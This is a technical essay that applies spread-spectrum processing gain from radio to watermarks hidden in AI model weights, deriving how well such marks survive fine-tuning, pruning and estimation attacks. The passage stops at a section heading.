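# Spread-spectrum processing gain as a model for weight watermarks that survive fine-tuning and pruning

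## Leaked model weights and the marks hidden in them

A weight watermark is a secret pattern that the owner of an AI model puts into the model's parameters to recognise a copy later. Several designs borrow from spread-spectrum radio, in which a receiver with a secret code can pick out a signal far weaker than the interference around it. Radio engineers can calculate in advance how much interference such a link can tolerate. A similar calculation would help model owners predict whether a watermark will survive if someone who takes the model retrains it, removes some of its weights or rounds them off.

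A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that it multiplies by and adds. According to the policy research organisation RAND (2024), the weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage. That is a lot of data to steal, but it is still a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate on its own servers, with the research know-how behind a model, which is in documents, conversations and people's heads.

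The file is also nearly all that a thief needs. RAND cited costs of $78 million to train GPT-4 and less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) once the weights exist. The thief must also know the architecture, meaning how the layers fit together, but RAND thought someone might infer it from the weights. The owner's usage rules and monitoring stay on the owner's servers, and the owner cannot recall a copy. *Background*, a 2024 chapter on open-weight models from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that a hosting site can take a file down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. Weights from Meta and the French company Mistral have both leaked in this way.

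If a company finds a stranger selling access to a model that behaves much like its own, it may want to show that the stranger's model was derived from the company's. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how this dispute can arise when a private model leaks or when somebody takes an openly released model and breaks the terms of its licence. If the company gave the model to fifty customers, it will also want to know whose copy leaked, which proof of descent can't show. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) makes this point about licensed models that run on customers' own hardware, and proposes putting a different mark in every copy.

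The recipient of a marked copy can be a location, such as a data centre or server, rather than a customer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a language model to record the copy's time and origin. A company that later finds its stolen weights could use the message to work out when and where the theft happened, fix the vulnerability and take legal action.

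Whether a leaked model descends from another is a yes-or-no question, so a mark that is either present or absent is enough. Identifying one customer among a thousand takes a message of at least ten bits, which can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The number of message bits is the mark's payload. The standards body MPAI's specification for neural network watermarking reserves "detection" for finding a known mark and "decoding" for extracting the payload.

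### A pattern in the numbers

The owner of a model can mark it by choosing a million of its weights and drawing a secret random +1 or −1 for each. The owner nudges each weight up a little if its number is +1 and down a little if it is −1. The sequence of numbers is the spreading code, each number is a chip, and the weights before marking are the host weights. To look for the mark in a suspect model, the owner runs a correlator, a detector that multiplies each of the chosen weights by its chip and adds up the results. A single weight is useless as evidence because the nudge is much smaller than the ordinary differences between weights, but the combined effect of a million nudges is hard to attribute to chance. To write a 0 instead of a 1, the owner reverses every nudge in the block of weights that holds that bit.

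Some owners embed the pattern during training by adding a term to the loss that training minimises. In *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, Li, Wang and Barni (2021) thought this was the only workable method, because it would be difficult to estimate how changing the weights directly would affect the network's performance. Brown and colleagues did change the weights directly after training, which took a tenth of a second for the one layer they changed.

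Most public discussion of AI watermarks is about marks in generated text, not in weights. To mark text, the software that picks each next word favours some words by a secret rule, and a detector that has the rule checks whether those words turn up too often. Such a mark can show that a passage came from a certain model. Xu and colleagues explain that it usually doesn't help an owner whose weights have leaked, because the software around the model adds the mark, and a thief who has the weights can run them with different software.

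In a borderline kind of weight watermark, the owner alters the weights so that the model itself produces marked text, whatever software runs it. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) study such a scheme in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*. The pattern travels with the released weights, but the owner reads it from the model's output.

A trigger-based mark is different again. The owner trains the model to respond in some odd, prearranged way to secret inputs, and later sends those inputs to a suspect service to see what comes back. The great practical advantage is that the owner never needs the suspect file. Reading a spread code out of the weights does require the file, and Liu and colleagues expect an owner to get it through a court order or by buying a copy on the grey market. (Their own scheme mixes the methods. Secret trigger words change which parts of the network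 handle the text, and the owner can look for the effect in the model's output or for its cause in the weights.)

MPAI also distinguishes watermarks from fingerprints. A fingerprint is a set of features that the owner extracts from a model without changing it, then compares with the features of the suspect model. The comparison can be enough to show that the suspect model derives from the owner's, but it cannot show which customer leaked it, because customers who received identical files have identical fingerprints. Xu and colleagues also use "fingerprint" for weight watermarks, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether anybody altered the model.

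### What people do to a model once they have it

People fine-tune, prune and round off the weights of models they have every right to use. A thief who knew nothing about watermarks might do the same, so a mark that could not survive these operations would be of little value even against that thief.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, usually to fit it to a particular job. It costs far less than training from scratch. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, moving each in whatever direction reduces the model's errors on the new data.

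Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a cheaper variant. Liu and colleagues describe it for a single matrix of weights, W. The user freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. At the end the user can fold the result back in:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, the user trains 131,072 numbers instead. After the merge, nearly every entry of W may have changed, but the changes are far from independent because every row of BA is a mixture of the 16 rows of A.

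Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights already closest to zero, because removing them should affect the network least. Both MPAI and Li and colleagues use "pruning" in this sense. Random pruning is a cruder method that removes weights at random. Some watermark experiments use it, including some that Li and colleagues report, but results for random pruning may not carry over to magnitude pruning.

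Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. A weight cut from 16 bits to four, for example, has only sixteen possible values. Quantisation makes the file smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, but it also shifts each weight slightly, by an amount that depends on where the weight lay between two permitted values.

In distillation, the thief sends the model a large number of inputs, collects the outputs and trains a new network to imitate them. The new network's weights never contained the nudges, so a correlator has nothing to detect. Watermarking papers tend to exclude this attack. Liu and colleagues assume a thief who cannot afford large-scale distillation. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests one restricted form of distillation and offers no guarantee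 when the new network can arrange its internal workings freely. This seems a fair limit for a mark in the weights, but it means that "robust" never covers a thief with enough money to train a replacement.

### Harmlessness, payload and robustness

An owner wants the marked model to work as well as the unmarked one, and the mark to carry enough bits and survive changes such as fine-tuning and pruning. Li and colleagues, who call harmlessness "fidelity" and payload "capacity", draw these three goals as a triangle because improving one generally worsens another.

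Larger nudges are easier to find after the weights have changed, but they disturb the network more. The owner could instead keep the nudges small and use more weights for each bit. Giving all million nudged weights to a single bit would make it very sturdy, but a one-bit message is useless. If each bit has its own block of weights, a 100-bit message leaves 10,000 weights per bit, and a 128-bit message leaves fewer than 8,000. Marking more weights helps until the owner runs out of them or the many small disturbances together start to affect the model's output. Bits can also share weights if each has its own code, but then each bit interferes slightly with the others.

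The usual measure of damage to a message is the bit error rate, the share of message bits that the owner misreads. Even if each bit has only a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, a 128-bit message is entirely correct only about 28% of the time. Owners therefore add error-correcting bits, which let the decoder repair a limited number of mistakes but take up room that the message could have used.

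A detector can also mistakenly find a mark in a model that doesn't contain it. Li and colleagues consider it impossible to reduce the chance of this to zero, so the designer has to estimate it and set the detector's threshold high enough to keep it low. A higher threshold requires a stronger mark. False matches are more serious when each customer has a separate code, because they wrongly implicate a particular customer.

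### Reading the mark with and without the original

Blind detection uses only the code and the suspect weights. Informed detection first subtracts the stored original weights from the suspect weights, then searches the difference for the code.

The difference can be large. Suppose a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, the owner's watermark changes it by 0.0002, and later fine-tuning changes it by 0.001. In blind detection, the host weights are themselves interference, a hundred times the size of the watermark, and fine-tuning barely adds to it. Subtracting the host weights leaves only the fine-tuning changes as interference, and these are only five times the size of the watermark.

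Researchers on image and video watermarks disagreed about whether a detector benefits from having the original. Some theoretical work suggested that a good enough embedding method makes it unnecessary. Cox, Kalker and colleagues (2005), in *Informed Detection Revisited*, questioned whether the assumptions behind that result fit real watermarks. The theory dealt only with interference from the host, whereas their video detector used the original both to remove that interference and to undo distortions introduced after marking. Both uses might help an owner of model weights. A correlator needs synchronisation, which means matching each chip to its weight, and the owner can use a stored original to align the suspect weights.

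Li and colleagues held that the distinction between informed and blind detection makes no sense for neural networks, because no unmarked original exists. That is true if the owner trained the mark in from the start, but not if the owner added it to finished weights. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the owner keeps the unmarked base model secret and releases only marked copies, so the owner can subtract the original from any suspect model. *Digital Watermarking Security* names ownership disputes as a natural use for informed detection, since the owner can be expected to have the original.

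### What the thief knows

An owner would be unwise to assume that the thief knows nothing about the scheme. *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) applies Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography to watermarking, which means assuming that the opponent knows the method and lacks only the key. For a spread-spectrum mark, the key is the spreading code, plus the choice of weights that carry it if the owner kept that secret too.

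A code-blind attack is a change to the weights that the thief chooses without knowing the code. Cayre and colleagues list three strategies against a mark's robustness, and each has a counterpart in weights. The thief can remove some of the mark's energy, as pruning does when it zeroes marked weights. The thief can jam the mark by adding other changes through fine-tuning, random noise or a second watermark with a new code. Or the thief can desynchronise the mark, for instance by reordering the network's internal units so that the owner's chips line up with the wrong weights.

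In other attacks, the opponent tries to learn about the code. Two customers with differently marked copies of one model can subtract one file from the other, which cancels the host weights for them just as it does for the owner. Cayre and colleagues treat such attacks as a matter of security, which is separate from robustness, so a robust mark can still be insecure. They measure security by how many marked works an opponent must observe to estimate the key well enough.

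A thief can alter a stolen model only so much, because it must remain worth using and repairing any damage takes computing time. This limit corresponds loosely to the power of a jammer's transmitter.

A radio jammer without the code can transmit loudly, but most of its power cancels out in the correlator's sum, and only a small part is left to disturb the reading. A thief who fine-tunes or prunes a model also changes millions of weights without knowing the direction of any of the owner's nudges. It is less clear that most of these changes would cancel out too. The jammer's noise is unrelated to the code, at least in the textbook case, but the thief's changes may be related to the nudges. Fine-tuning depends on how the network behaves and magnitude pruning depends on how large each weight is, and the nudges have altered both, if only slightly.

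## What processing gain is in radio and in marked images

An eight-chip code is short enough to show by hand how a jammer's power cancels. Suppose a sender and a receiver share the code + + + − + − − −, where each chip is one unit high. The sender transmits the code unchanged to send a 1 and reverses every sign to send a 0. A jammer who doesn't know the code adds three units to some chips and subtracts three from others.

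| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitted chip | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interference | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| Received value | +4 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −4 |
| Received value × chip | +4 | −2 | −2 | +4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |

The correlator adds up the bottom row and gets +2. A positive total means 1, so the receiver has read the bit correctly. The signal contributed +8, since a chip multiplied by itself is always +1. The interference could have contributed as much as −24, but multiplying by the code made three of its terms positive and five negative, so it contributed only −6.

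The margin in that example was small. If the jammer picks the eight signs at random, 37 of the 256 patterns cause a wrong reading, or about one in seven. Longer codes are much more reliable. *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications* (Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein, 1982) gives an example with a 200-chip code and a jammer that again has nine times the signal's energy. The receiver misreads about 1.5 bits in a million.

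### Why the signal outgrows the interference

Call the height of each chip a, the bit b (+1 or −1), the chips c₁ to c_N and the interference on each chip j₁ to j_N. The receiver gets

yᵢ = a·b·cᵢ + jᵢ

and the correlator's total is

T = N·a·b + Σ cᵢjᵢ

The first term is the signal, which grows in proportion to N. The second is a sum of N numbers whose signs the code randomizes, so it averages zero over all possible codes. Its typical size is the square root of its average square. Squaring the sum gives the N squares jᵢ² plus products of different terms, such as c₁j₁ × c₂j₂, which average zero because two independent chips agree as often as they differ. If the interference has a typical size of σ, the squares add up to Nσ², so the typical size of the sum is σ√N.

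Dividing one by the other gives

N·a / (σ√N) = √N · a/σ

This is the z-score, the correlator's output measured against what interference alone would produce. Engineers usually compare powers, which are squares of amplitudes. The power ratio is a²/σ² before the correlator and N·a²/σ² after it. N is the processing gain, which *Origins of Spread Spectrum Communications* defines as the factor by which the correlator multiplies the ratio of signal power to interference power. In decibels the gain is 10 log₁₀ N, which is 9 dB for eight chips, 23 dB for 200 and 60 dB for a million.

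This argument holds whether the jammer sends a steady tone, a burst or any other pattern, as long as the pattern doesn't depend on the code. The interference need not be random because the code provides the randomness. Pickholtz and colleagues prove a more general form. They suppose the data need D dimensions (numbers the sender can set independently) and the code hides them among n. The receiver then gains a factor of n/D, however the jammer divides a fixed amount of energy.

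Engineers can't use all the gain to resist jammers. They subtract the signal-to-interference ratio the receiver needs for an acceptable error rate, along with equipment losses, and call the remainder the jamming margin. With a gain of 23 dB, a requirement of 10 dB and losses of 2 dB, the margin is 11 dB, so the link tolerates a jammer about 12.6 times as powerful as the signal.

Processing gain can mislead because it describes average power. Pickholtz and colleagues warn that it "must not be automatically extrapolated to anything else". They give the example of a radio that hops among 100 frequencies and sends one bit on each hop. Its processing gain is 20 dB, but a jammer transmitting on one frequency can still spoil about one hop in a hundred, which is too many errors for most uses. A jammer can do similar damage to a direct-sequence link by concentrating its power in short, strong pulses.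 The usual remedy is error correction.

### Thermal noise is different

Spreading a signal gives no advantage against the thermal noise in the receiver's own circuits if the sender has a fixed amount of energy for each bit.

Energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so eight units of energy can produce either one chip 2.83 units high or eight chips one unit high. Suppose thermal noise adds a random amount of typical size 1 to every chip. The single tall chip is 2.83 times the size of the noise. The eight small chips add up to 8 and the noise on them to √8, or 2.83, so the ratio is again 2.83. The correlator multiplies the signal-to-noise power ratio by eight, which only undoes the eightfold reduction caused by spreading the energy over eight chips.

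Thermal noise is white, meaning it has the same power at every frequency, so each additional chip adds as much noise as the one before. White noise is modeled as having infinite total power, and the *Spread Spectrum Communications Handbook, Electronic Edition*, starts from this model in designing against jammers, whose power is finite.

In the eight-chip example, the jammer has 72 units of energy for each bit and the sender has eight. If the sender spreads those eight units over 800 chips instead, each chip is 0.1 high. But the jammer must also spread its 72 units over the 800 chips, which comes to 0.3 per chip. The signal then adds up to 80 and the interference to about 8.5. With eight chips, the total signal was slightly weaker than the total interference. With 800, it is more than nine times as strong, although neither side uses more energy. The jammer could avoid this by putting all 72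 units in the direction of the code, so the code has to be secret.

The benefit of spreading a watermark depends on what stays fixed as the number of marked pixels, N, grows. The person marking a picture usually limits the change to each pixel rather than the sum of all the changes. Marking twice as many pixels then doubles the mark's energy by disturbing more of the picture, which helps the correlator even against white noise. If the total disturbance is fixed instead, spreading alone gives no advantage against interference present in every pixel.

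### Losing the place in the code

If the sender repeats the eight-chip code and the receiver is one chip late, the receiver multiplies each value by the chip meant for its neighbour. Four of the products are then +1 and four are −1, so the signal adds up to zero, while the interference is as strong as before.

Radio engineers deliberately choose codes that behave like this. The long pseudorandom sequences that Pickholtz and colleagues describe give a total of L when a sequence of L chips lines up with itself, and −1 at any other whole-chip shift. An echo that arrives a chip or more late therefore mostly cancels. This helps against a repeater jammer, an opponent who records the transmission and plays it back. The derivation above doesn't apply to such a jammer, because the interference contains the code even though the jammer doesn't know it. *The Spread Spectrum Concept* develops processing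 gain for independent interference and deals with repeater jammers separately, through the properties of the code.

Even if the receiver is misaligned by only a tenth of a chip, the signal loses 10% of its amplitude and 19% of its power, enough to multiply the error rate several times. A receiver therefore begins by searching for the right alignment. In a simple design, it tries one alignment, checks whether the correlator's output passes a threshold, and if not, shifts the code by half a chip and tries again. A tracking circuit then holds the alignment. The search is practical because the delay is a single unknown number, whereas someone who reorders the units of a neural network can create far more possible alignments.

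### From radio to pictures and sound

Cox, Kilian and colleagues applied the method to images in *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia* (1997). They used the discrete cosine transform to describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Leaving out the average brightness, they changed the strength of each of the 1,000 strongest patterns by a small random percentage. The mark was a list of 1,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of a row of +1s and −1s. They put it in the most visible parts of the picture because an attacker can't strip those out unnoticed, as they could with faint details.

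Their detector was informed, meaning it had the original image. It subtracted that image from the one being tested, correlated the remainder with the mark, and scaled the result so that an unrelated mark would usually score between −3 and 3, about as often above zero as below. A perfect reading of 1,000 numbers scores about √1,000, or 32, so a damaged mark could lose much of its score and still be detected. The mark survived shrinking the image, heavy JPEG compression, cropping, printing followed by photocopying and scanning, and the averaging of five copies with different marks. Cox and colleagues also used the original to fill in the missing part of a cropped image, which put the surviving chips back in their places.

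Without an original, the detector has to find the alignment by other means. Kirovski and Malvar (2003), in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*, considered an attacker who slightly stretches a recording or makes its speed fluctuate. They repeated each chip over a small block of neighbouring times and frequencies and had the detector read only the middle of the block, so it would still read the right chip after a modest fluctuation. For steady changes of speed or pitch, the detector tried 105 combinations and kept the best.

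### The picture as interference

To a blind detector, the picture is interference too, and it is usually much stronger than the mark.

Suppose 1,000 pixels vary in brightness by about 50 levels around their average, and a mark shifts each by one level. If the code has as many +1s as −1s, the average brightness cancels. Averaged over the pixels, the correlator's output is then +1 or −1 from the mark, plus a contribution from the picture with a typical size of 50/√1,000, or about 1.6. The detector will misread about one bit in four even without an attack, a kind of error that Le Guelvouit and Pateux (2008) point out in *Wide spread spectrum watermarking with side information and interference cancellation*.

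Using 100,000 pixels would reduce the picture's contribution to 0.16, making the bit safe. Cleaning up the signal before correlating it also helps. Kirovski and Malvar filtered out the large, smooth variations in a recording's spectrum, which must have come from the music because the mark was too faint to cause them. This cut the interference power by a factor of almost four, so the detector needed only about a quarter as many values.

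Another remedy is available at the time of marking, because the embedder can see the picture and calculate what it will contribute to the correlator's output. In *Improved Spread Spectrum* (Malvar and Florencio, 2003), the embedder uses this to stop the picture from acting as noise. Suppose the 1,000 pixels contribute −1.6 and the bit is a 1. Ordinary spreading would bring the output to −0.6, which the detector would read as a 0. An embedder that cancels the picture's contribution completely shifts the output by 2.6 instead of 1, bringing it to +1. This disturbs the picture more, so the embedder may prefer to cancel only part of the contribution. With longer codes, the contribution shrinks and cancelling it disturbs the picture less. Malvar and Florencio reported gains of 20 dB over ordinary spreading in some examples.

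Chen and Wornell (1999), in *Provably robust digital watermarking*, went further and used the picture's contribution as a starting point. The embedder rounds it to the nearest value in one of two permitted sets, one for 0 and another for 1. Multiples of 4 could mean 0, and the values halfway between them (−6, −2, 2, 6 and so on) could mean 1. A contribution of −1.6 would then move to −2 to write a 1, or to 0 to write a 0. The detector finds the nearest permitted value without needing the original −1.6, and it reads the bit correctly as long as later damage has shifted the output by less than 1.

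Chen and Wornell compared rounding with plain spreading at equal distortion. If the picture is 1,000 times as powerful as the later damage (30 dB), rounding gives a signal-to-noise ratio 28.8 dB better. If the detector could subtract the picture, rounding would be only 1.25 dB worse. They also showed that, for bell-curve noise, the best possible scheme carries as many bits when the detector lacks the original as when it has it. The argument goes back to 1983, when the information theorist Max Costa compared the problem to writing on dirty paper. A writer who can see the dirt can convey as much as on a clean sheet, even if the reader can't tell dirt from ink. Cox and Kalker's 2005 paper on video questioned this theoretical case against informed detection.

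Rounding can fail when the picture's contrast changes. If someone raises the contrast by half, an output of −2 becomes −3, midway between a 1 and a 0. Plain spreading isn't affected, because its detector uses only the sign of the output, and Malvar and Florencio say that their method also avoids this weakness. A thesis, *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007), argues that schemes which cancel the picture's interference are hard to combine with models of what the eye notices, and suggests that this discourages their use in practice. Chen and Wornell saw no such difficulty. In their scheme, an engineer keeps a code already tuned to the eye and replaces only the addition step with rounding, so the distortion keeps its shape. They may be right about a code chosen in advance, but it is less clear that this works if the shape must adapt to each picture.

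### Guessing the mark instead of drowning it

A radio jammer adds something to the signal. Someone who has a marked picture can also study it.

If every pixel in a patch of clear sky has a brightness of 200, marking might change the values to 201, 199, 199, 201, 201 and so on. Anyone can guess that the original value is the average and that the differences from it are the mark. Replacing each pixel with the average removes the mark and changes each pixel by only one level. If the mark covered 10,000 pixels and the attacker tried to hide it under random noise instead, bringing the z-score down to 3 would take about 33 levels of noise per pixel, which would be obvious in a clear sky.

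The attacker made this change without knowing the code, yet the change is the code with its signs reversed. The √N rule assumes that the change is independent of the code. An attacker who doesn't know the code can still make a change that depends on it, because the attacker works from the marked picture, which depends on the code.

Most pictures aren't clear sky, so the attacker has to make a statistical guess. Su and Girod (2002), in *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking*, analysed an attacker who makes the guess with the smallest average squared error and subtracts some multiple of it. They call this the Wiener attack. In a simple model with bell-curve statistics, the best guess at the mark in any one frequency component is a fixed fraction of the observed value:

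σ_w² / (σ_x² + σ_w²)

Here σ_w is the typical size of the mark and σ_x that of the picture. If the picture is 100 times as large as the mark, the fraction is about one in 10,000, and subtracting the guess changes almost nothing. If the two are equal, the fraction is a half. Natural pictures are strong at coarse scales and weak at fine ones, whereas a random row of +1s and −1s is equally strong at every scale. Much of the mark therefore lies at fine scales, where the attacker can guess it well and remove it with little harm to the picture.

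Su and Girod showed that, against a fixed correlator, no other attack in a broad class of filters lowers the expected correlation more for the same damage. In an earlier paper, *Fundamental performance limits of power-spectrum condition-compliant watermarks* (Su and Girod, 2000), the best attack combined this filter with added noise. Their defence is to make the mark's power proportional to the picture's at every frequency. Subtracting the guess then removes the same fraction at every frequency, which only dims the whole picture evenly, mark included. The 1997 image scheme comes close to this because it alters each pattern by a percentage of that pattern's strength.

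Protection against one attack can make another easier. Kirovski and Malvar repeat chips to keep the detector aligned, but the repetition also gives the attacker several copies of each chip to average. They knew of this danger and modified their detector to undo the estimation attack, so that the attacker would again have to add noise in proportion to the recording. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking*, Venkatesan and Jakubowski nonetheless say that the scheme resists ordinary signal processing well but fails against estimation attacks, citing work by Venkatesan and others for the failure. They make the same distinction about spread-spectrum marks in general and call the ultimate security of such marks questionable.

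### A recent test on images

In *SpreadMark*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) added a spread code to an image watermark that uses neural networks to embed and read the mark. They had measured nine existing schemes and found that each message bit occupied only a small part of the picture. SpreadMark gives every bit its own random code covering the whole picture. A neural network suppresses the picture's content before a correlator reads the bits. A second network reads them in parallel in case the correlator loses alignment with the code.

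Song and colleagues' theorem is a version of the √N rule. If an attack shifts the correlator's input by a total amount B, independently of the codes, the chance of misreading a bit is at most exp(−α²d²/2KB²), where α is the strength of the mark, d the number of pixels and K the number of bits. In the main experiments d was 16,384 and K was 30, the equivalent of about 546 pixels per bit. They acknowledge that independence "does not hold automatically" for an attacker who has seen the marked picture, and that the theorem doesn't cover compression or denoising.

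They set the detector to raise a false alarm on at most 1% of unmarked pictures. On 500 photographs from the COCO collection, SpreadMark detected every mark after JPEG compression, added noise, or an attack that uses a neural network to compress the picture's features into fewer dimensions. After regeneration, in which an image generator partly redraws the picture, SpreadMark still detected 77% of marks, against 61% for the next best scheme and almost none for three of the others. Spreading was not the only reason for this lead. In a separate comparison, leaving out a special training stage cut detection after regeneration from 81% to 51%. Some of the schemes that did worst also had much fainter marks.

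Blurring cut SpreadMark's detection rate to 12%, and cropping followed by enlargement cut it to 24%. Two older schemes, TrustMark and RivaGAN, stayed at 96% or better on both. These failures fit the earlier theory well. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which has the same effect as the clear-sky attack even if nobody is looking for a mark. With the blur that Song and colleagues used, each pixel keeps only about 4% of its own value, so a plain correlator would lose nearly all of a code that changes at random from one pixel to the next. Cropping and enlarging moves chips near the edge by several pixels, so the correlator multiplies the pixels there by the wrong chips.

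Detection after regeneration fell from 100% to nearly zero as pictures grew from 64 to 256 pixels on a side. The √N rule wouldn't suggest this, since the larger pictures give each bit sixteen times as many chips. Song and colleagues put the drop down to the code spreading more thinly over a larger picture. The attack itself may explain more. They enlarged every picture to 512 pixels on a side before the generator redrew it, so each chip became eight pixels wide in the smallest pictures but only two in the largest. An image generator is likely to keep the wider chips and redraw the narrower ones. If so, the extra chips helped little because they were all in detail that the generator replaced.

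## The same calculation for model weights

In the correlator's sum, a network's weights can take the place of a picture's pixels. Suppose the owner adds a·b·cᵢ to each of N weights, where a is the size of the nudge, b the bit (+1 or −1) and cᵢ the chip. Whoever takes the model then changes each weight by a further amount dᵢ, for instance by fine-tuning. The file that the owner eventually examines contains

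yᵢ = wᵢ + a·b·cᵢ + dᵢ

where wᵢ is the host weight. Let W be the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the host weights, which means the square root of their average square, and let D be the RMS size of the later changes.

*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) marks networks by the same kind of addition. It gives each message bit its own code covering all the marked weights and adds the codes together, much as mobile phone networks once let many callers share a frequency. Except where a source is cited, the derivations and figures below are original calculations, not measurements.

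### With and without the original weights

A blind detector multiplies each yᵢ by its chip and adds up the results:

T = N·a·b + Σ cᵢwᵢ + Σ cᵢdᵢ

The first term is the mark. The other two are interference, with typical sizes of W√N and D√N by the radio argument. They combine as squares, so

z (blind) = √N · a / √(W² + D²) ≈ √N · a/W

The approximation is good as long as the later changes are small compared with the weights.

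An informed detector subtracts wᵢ first, which leaves

z (informed) ≈ √N · a/D

when D is much larger than a. The condition is needed because the owner has to estimate the interference from the differences, and these contain the mark as well. Their RMS size is √(a² + D²). Putting that in place of D keeps the z-score from becoming infinite when nobody has touched the model. It levels off at √N instead.

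In the earlier example, a typical weight was 0.02, the nudge was 0.0002 and the fine-tuning change was 0.001. With those values, a blind detector needs about a million marked weights to reach a z-score of 10, while an informed detector needs 2,600.

Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, eliminate the host weights as a source of noise. They choose the marked weights before training, set them to the values of the code, and freeze them while the rest of the network learns. Later changes to these weights are then the only noise, even for a blind detector. If the frozen weights are of ordinary size, a equals W, and 100 weights per bit give a z-score of 10 even when retraining has changed each weight by as much as its own size. Owners can't use this method on a model that is already trained, and those who do use it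 must check that the network still learns well with some weights frozen.

### Length matters and shape does not

As in radio, the calculation needs the code to be random, but not the weights or the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Kirovski and Malvar used the same blind correlator on sound recordings. They calculated its error rates by treating the recording as independent draws from a bell curve, which they conceded was debatable. That assumption would be harder still to defend for a trained network, because its weights depend on each other in ways nobody can write down, and so do the changes from fine-tuning.

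The main lemma is as follows. Suppose someone fixes the changes d₁ to d_N without any knowledge of the code, and the chips are independent fair coin flips. Define the length of the change as

ℓ = √(d₁² + … + d_N²) = D√N

Then the interference S = Σ cᵢdᵢ averages zero over all codes, its RMS size is exactly ℓ, and for any positive x

P(S ≥ xℓ) ≤ exp(−x²/2)

The average and the RMS size follow from the radio derivation, where the products of different terms cancelled. The probability bound takes three more steps.

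First, pick any positive number λ and consider exp(λcᵢdᵢ). Averaged over the two values of the chip, it equals cosh(λdᵢ), and comparing the two power series term by term shows that this is never more than exp(λ²dᵢ²/2). Second, the chips are independent, so the averages multiply, and the average of exp(λS) is at most exp(λ²ℓ²/2). Third, the probability that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. This gives

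P(S ≥ xℓ) ≤ exp(λ²ℓ²/2 − λxℓ)

Choosing λ = x/ℓ turns the right-hand side into exp(−x²/2).

The result is a special case of an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states for any sum of independent bounded variables. For random signs, *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables* (Bentkus and Dzindzalieta, 2015) proves a sharper bound, that the chance of exceeding any level is at most about 3.178 times what a bell curve with the same standard deviation would give. No smaller constant works, because if only two weights change, by equal amounts, both chips line up with the changes one time in four, which is about 3.178 times the bell-curve figure. At x = 6, Hoeffding's bound is 15 in a billion and the sharper one is about three in a billion.

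The individual changes appear in these bounds only through ℓ. The same length could come from a large change to one layer or a tiny change to every weight in the model. It could also come from a merged LoRA update, which looks nothing like noise but, for a fixed length, disturbs the correlator no more than noise would. (The exact distribution of S does depend on the shape. A change to a single weight can only give +ℓ or −ℓ.)

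With several message bits, the length has to be counted separately for each bit's weights. A thief who retrains only one layer could ruin a bit stored entirely in that layer and leave the other bits alone. Tondi and colleagues scatter each bit's weights at random, partly to make those weights more likely to change independently of each other. The lemma only requires the changes to be independent of the code, but scattering still helps because it spreads the damage roughly evenly across the bits.

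### Seven billion weights

Suppose an owner changes every weight of a 7-billion-weight model by a thousandth of the RMS weight. The mark then has a millionth of the host weights' power, a ratio of −60 dB. Correlating over all the weights adds a processing gain of 10 log₁₀(7,000,000,000), or 98.5 dB, which raises the ratio to 38.5 dB, or 7,000 to one. The blind z-score is the square root of 7,000, about 84.

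A 64-bit payload leaves about 109 million weights per bit, which gives each bit a z-score of about 10.5. The chance of misreading a bit in an untouched copy is around one in 10²⁵. Pagnotta and colleagues spread every bit across all the weights, but the z-score is the same. For the same total disturbance per weight, each of the 64 codes has to be an eighth as strong, which lowers its z-score from 84 to 10.5. The researchers name the other bits' codes as one source of misread bits, but in a model this large the other 63 codes together are a thousand times smaller than the host weights.

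A thief who could add only unrelated noise would have no practical way to remove the watermark. Bringing the z-score from 84 down to 6 would take noise about 14 times as large as the weights. Garbling the 64-bit message would be a little easier, but with noise ten times as large as the weights, each bit would still have an 85% chance of being read correctly.

In real networks, RMS weight varies from layer to layer. In the four XceptionNet layers that Tondi and colleagues marked together, the variance of the weights ranged from 0.43 to 2.34, and they made the strength of the mark proportional to each layer's spread. If the owner does this and also divides each layer by its RMS weight before correlating, the ratio a/W is the same in every layer and the formula applies unchanged. Without the division, layers with large weights have too much influence on the correlation. The calculation also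 assumes that the file stores numbers precisely enough to record the nudge, which some common 16-bit formats don't.

The owner can see the host weights when adding the mark, so they can also cancel the host's contribution in advance, as Malvar and Florencio proposed. For a typical bit in the 7-billion-weight example, this would change the nudge by about a tenth, and the bit was already safe. Cancellation would help more with a small mark. A 100-bit message in a million weights, with nudges a hundredth of the RMS weight, has a blind z-score of only 1 per bit. About 16% of the bits would be read incorrectly even before anyone modified the model, and cancellation would correct all of them.

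### Trying a thousand customers' codes

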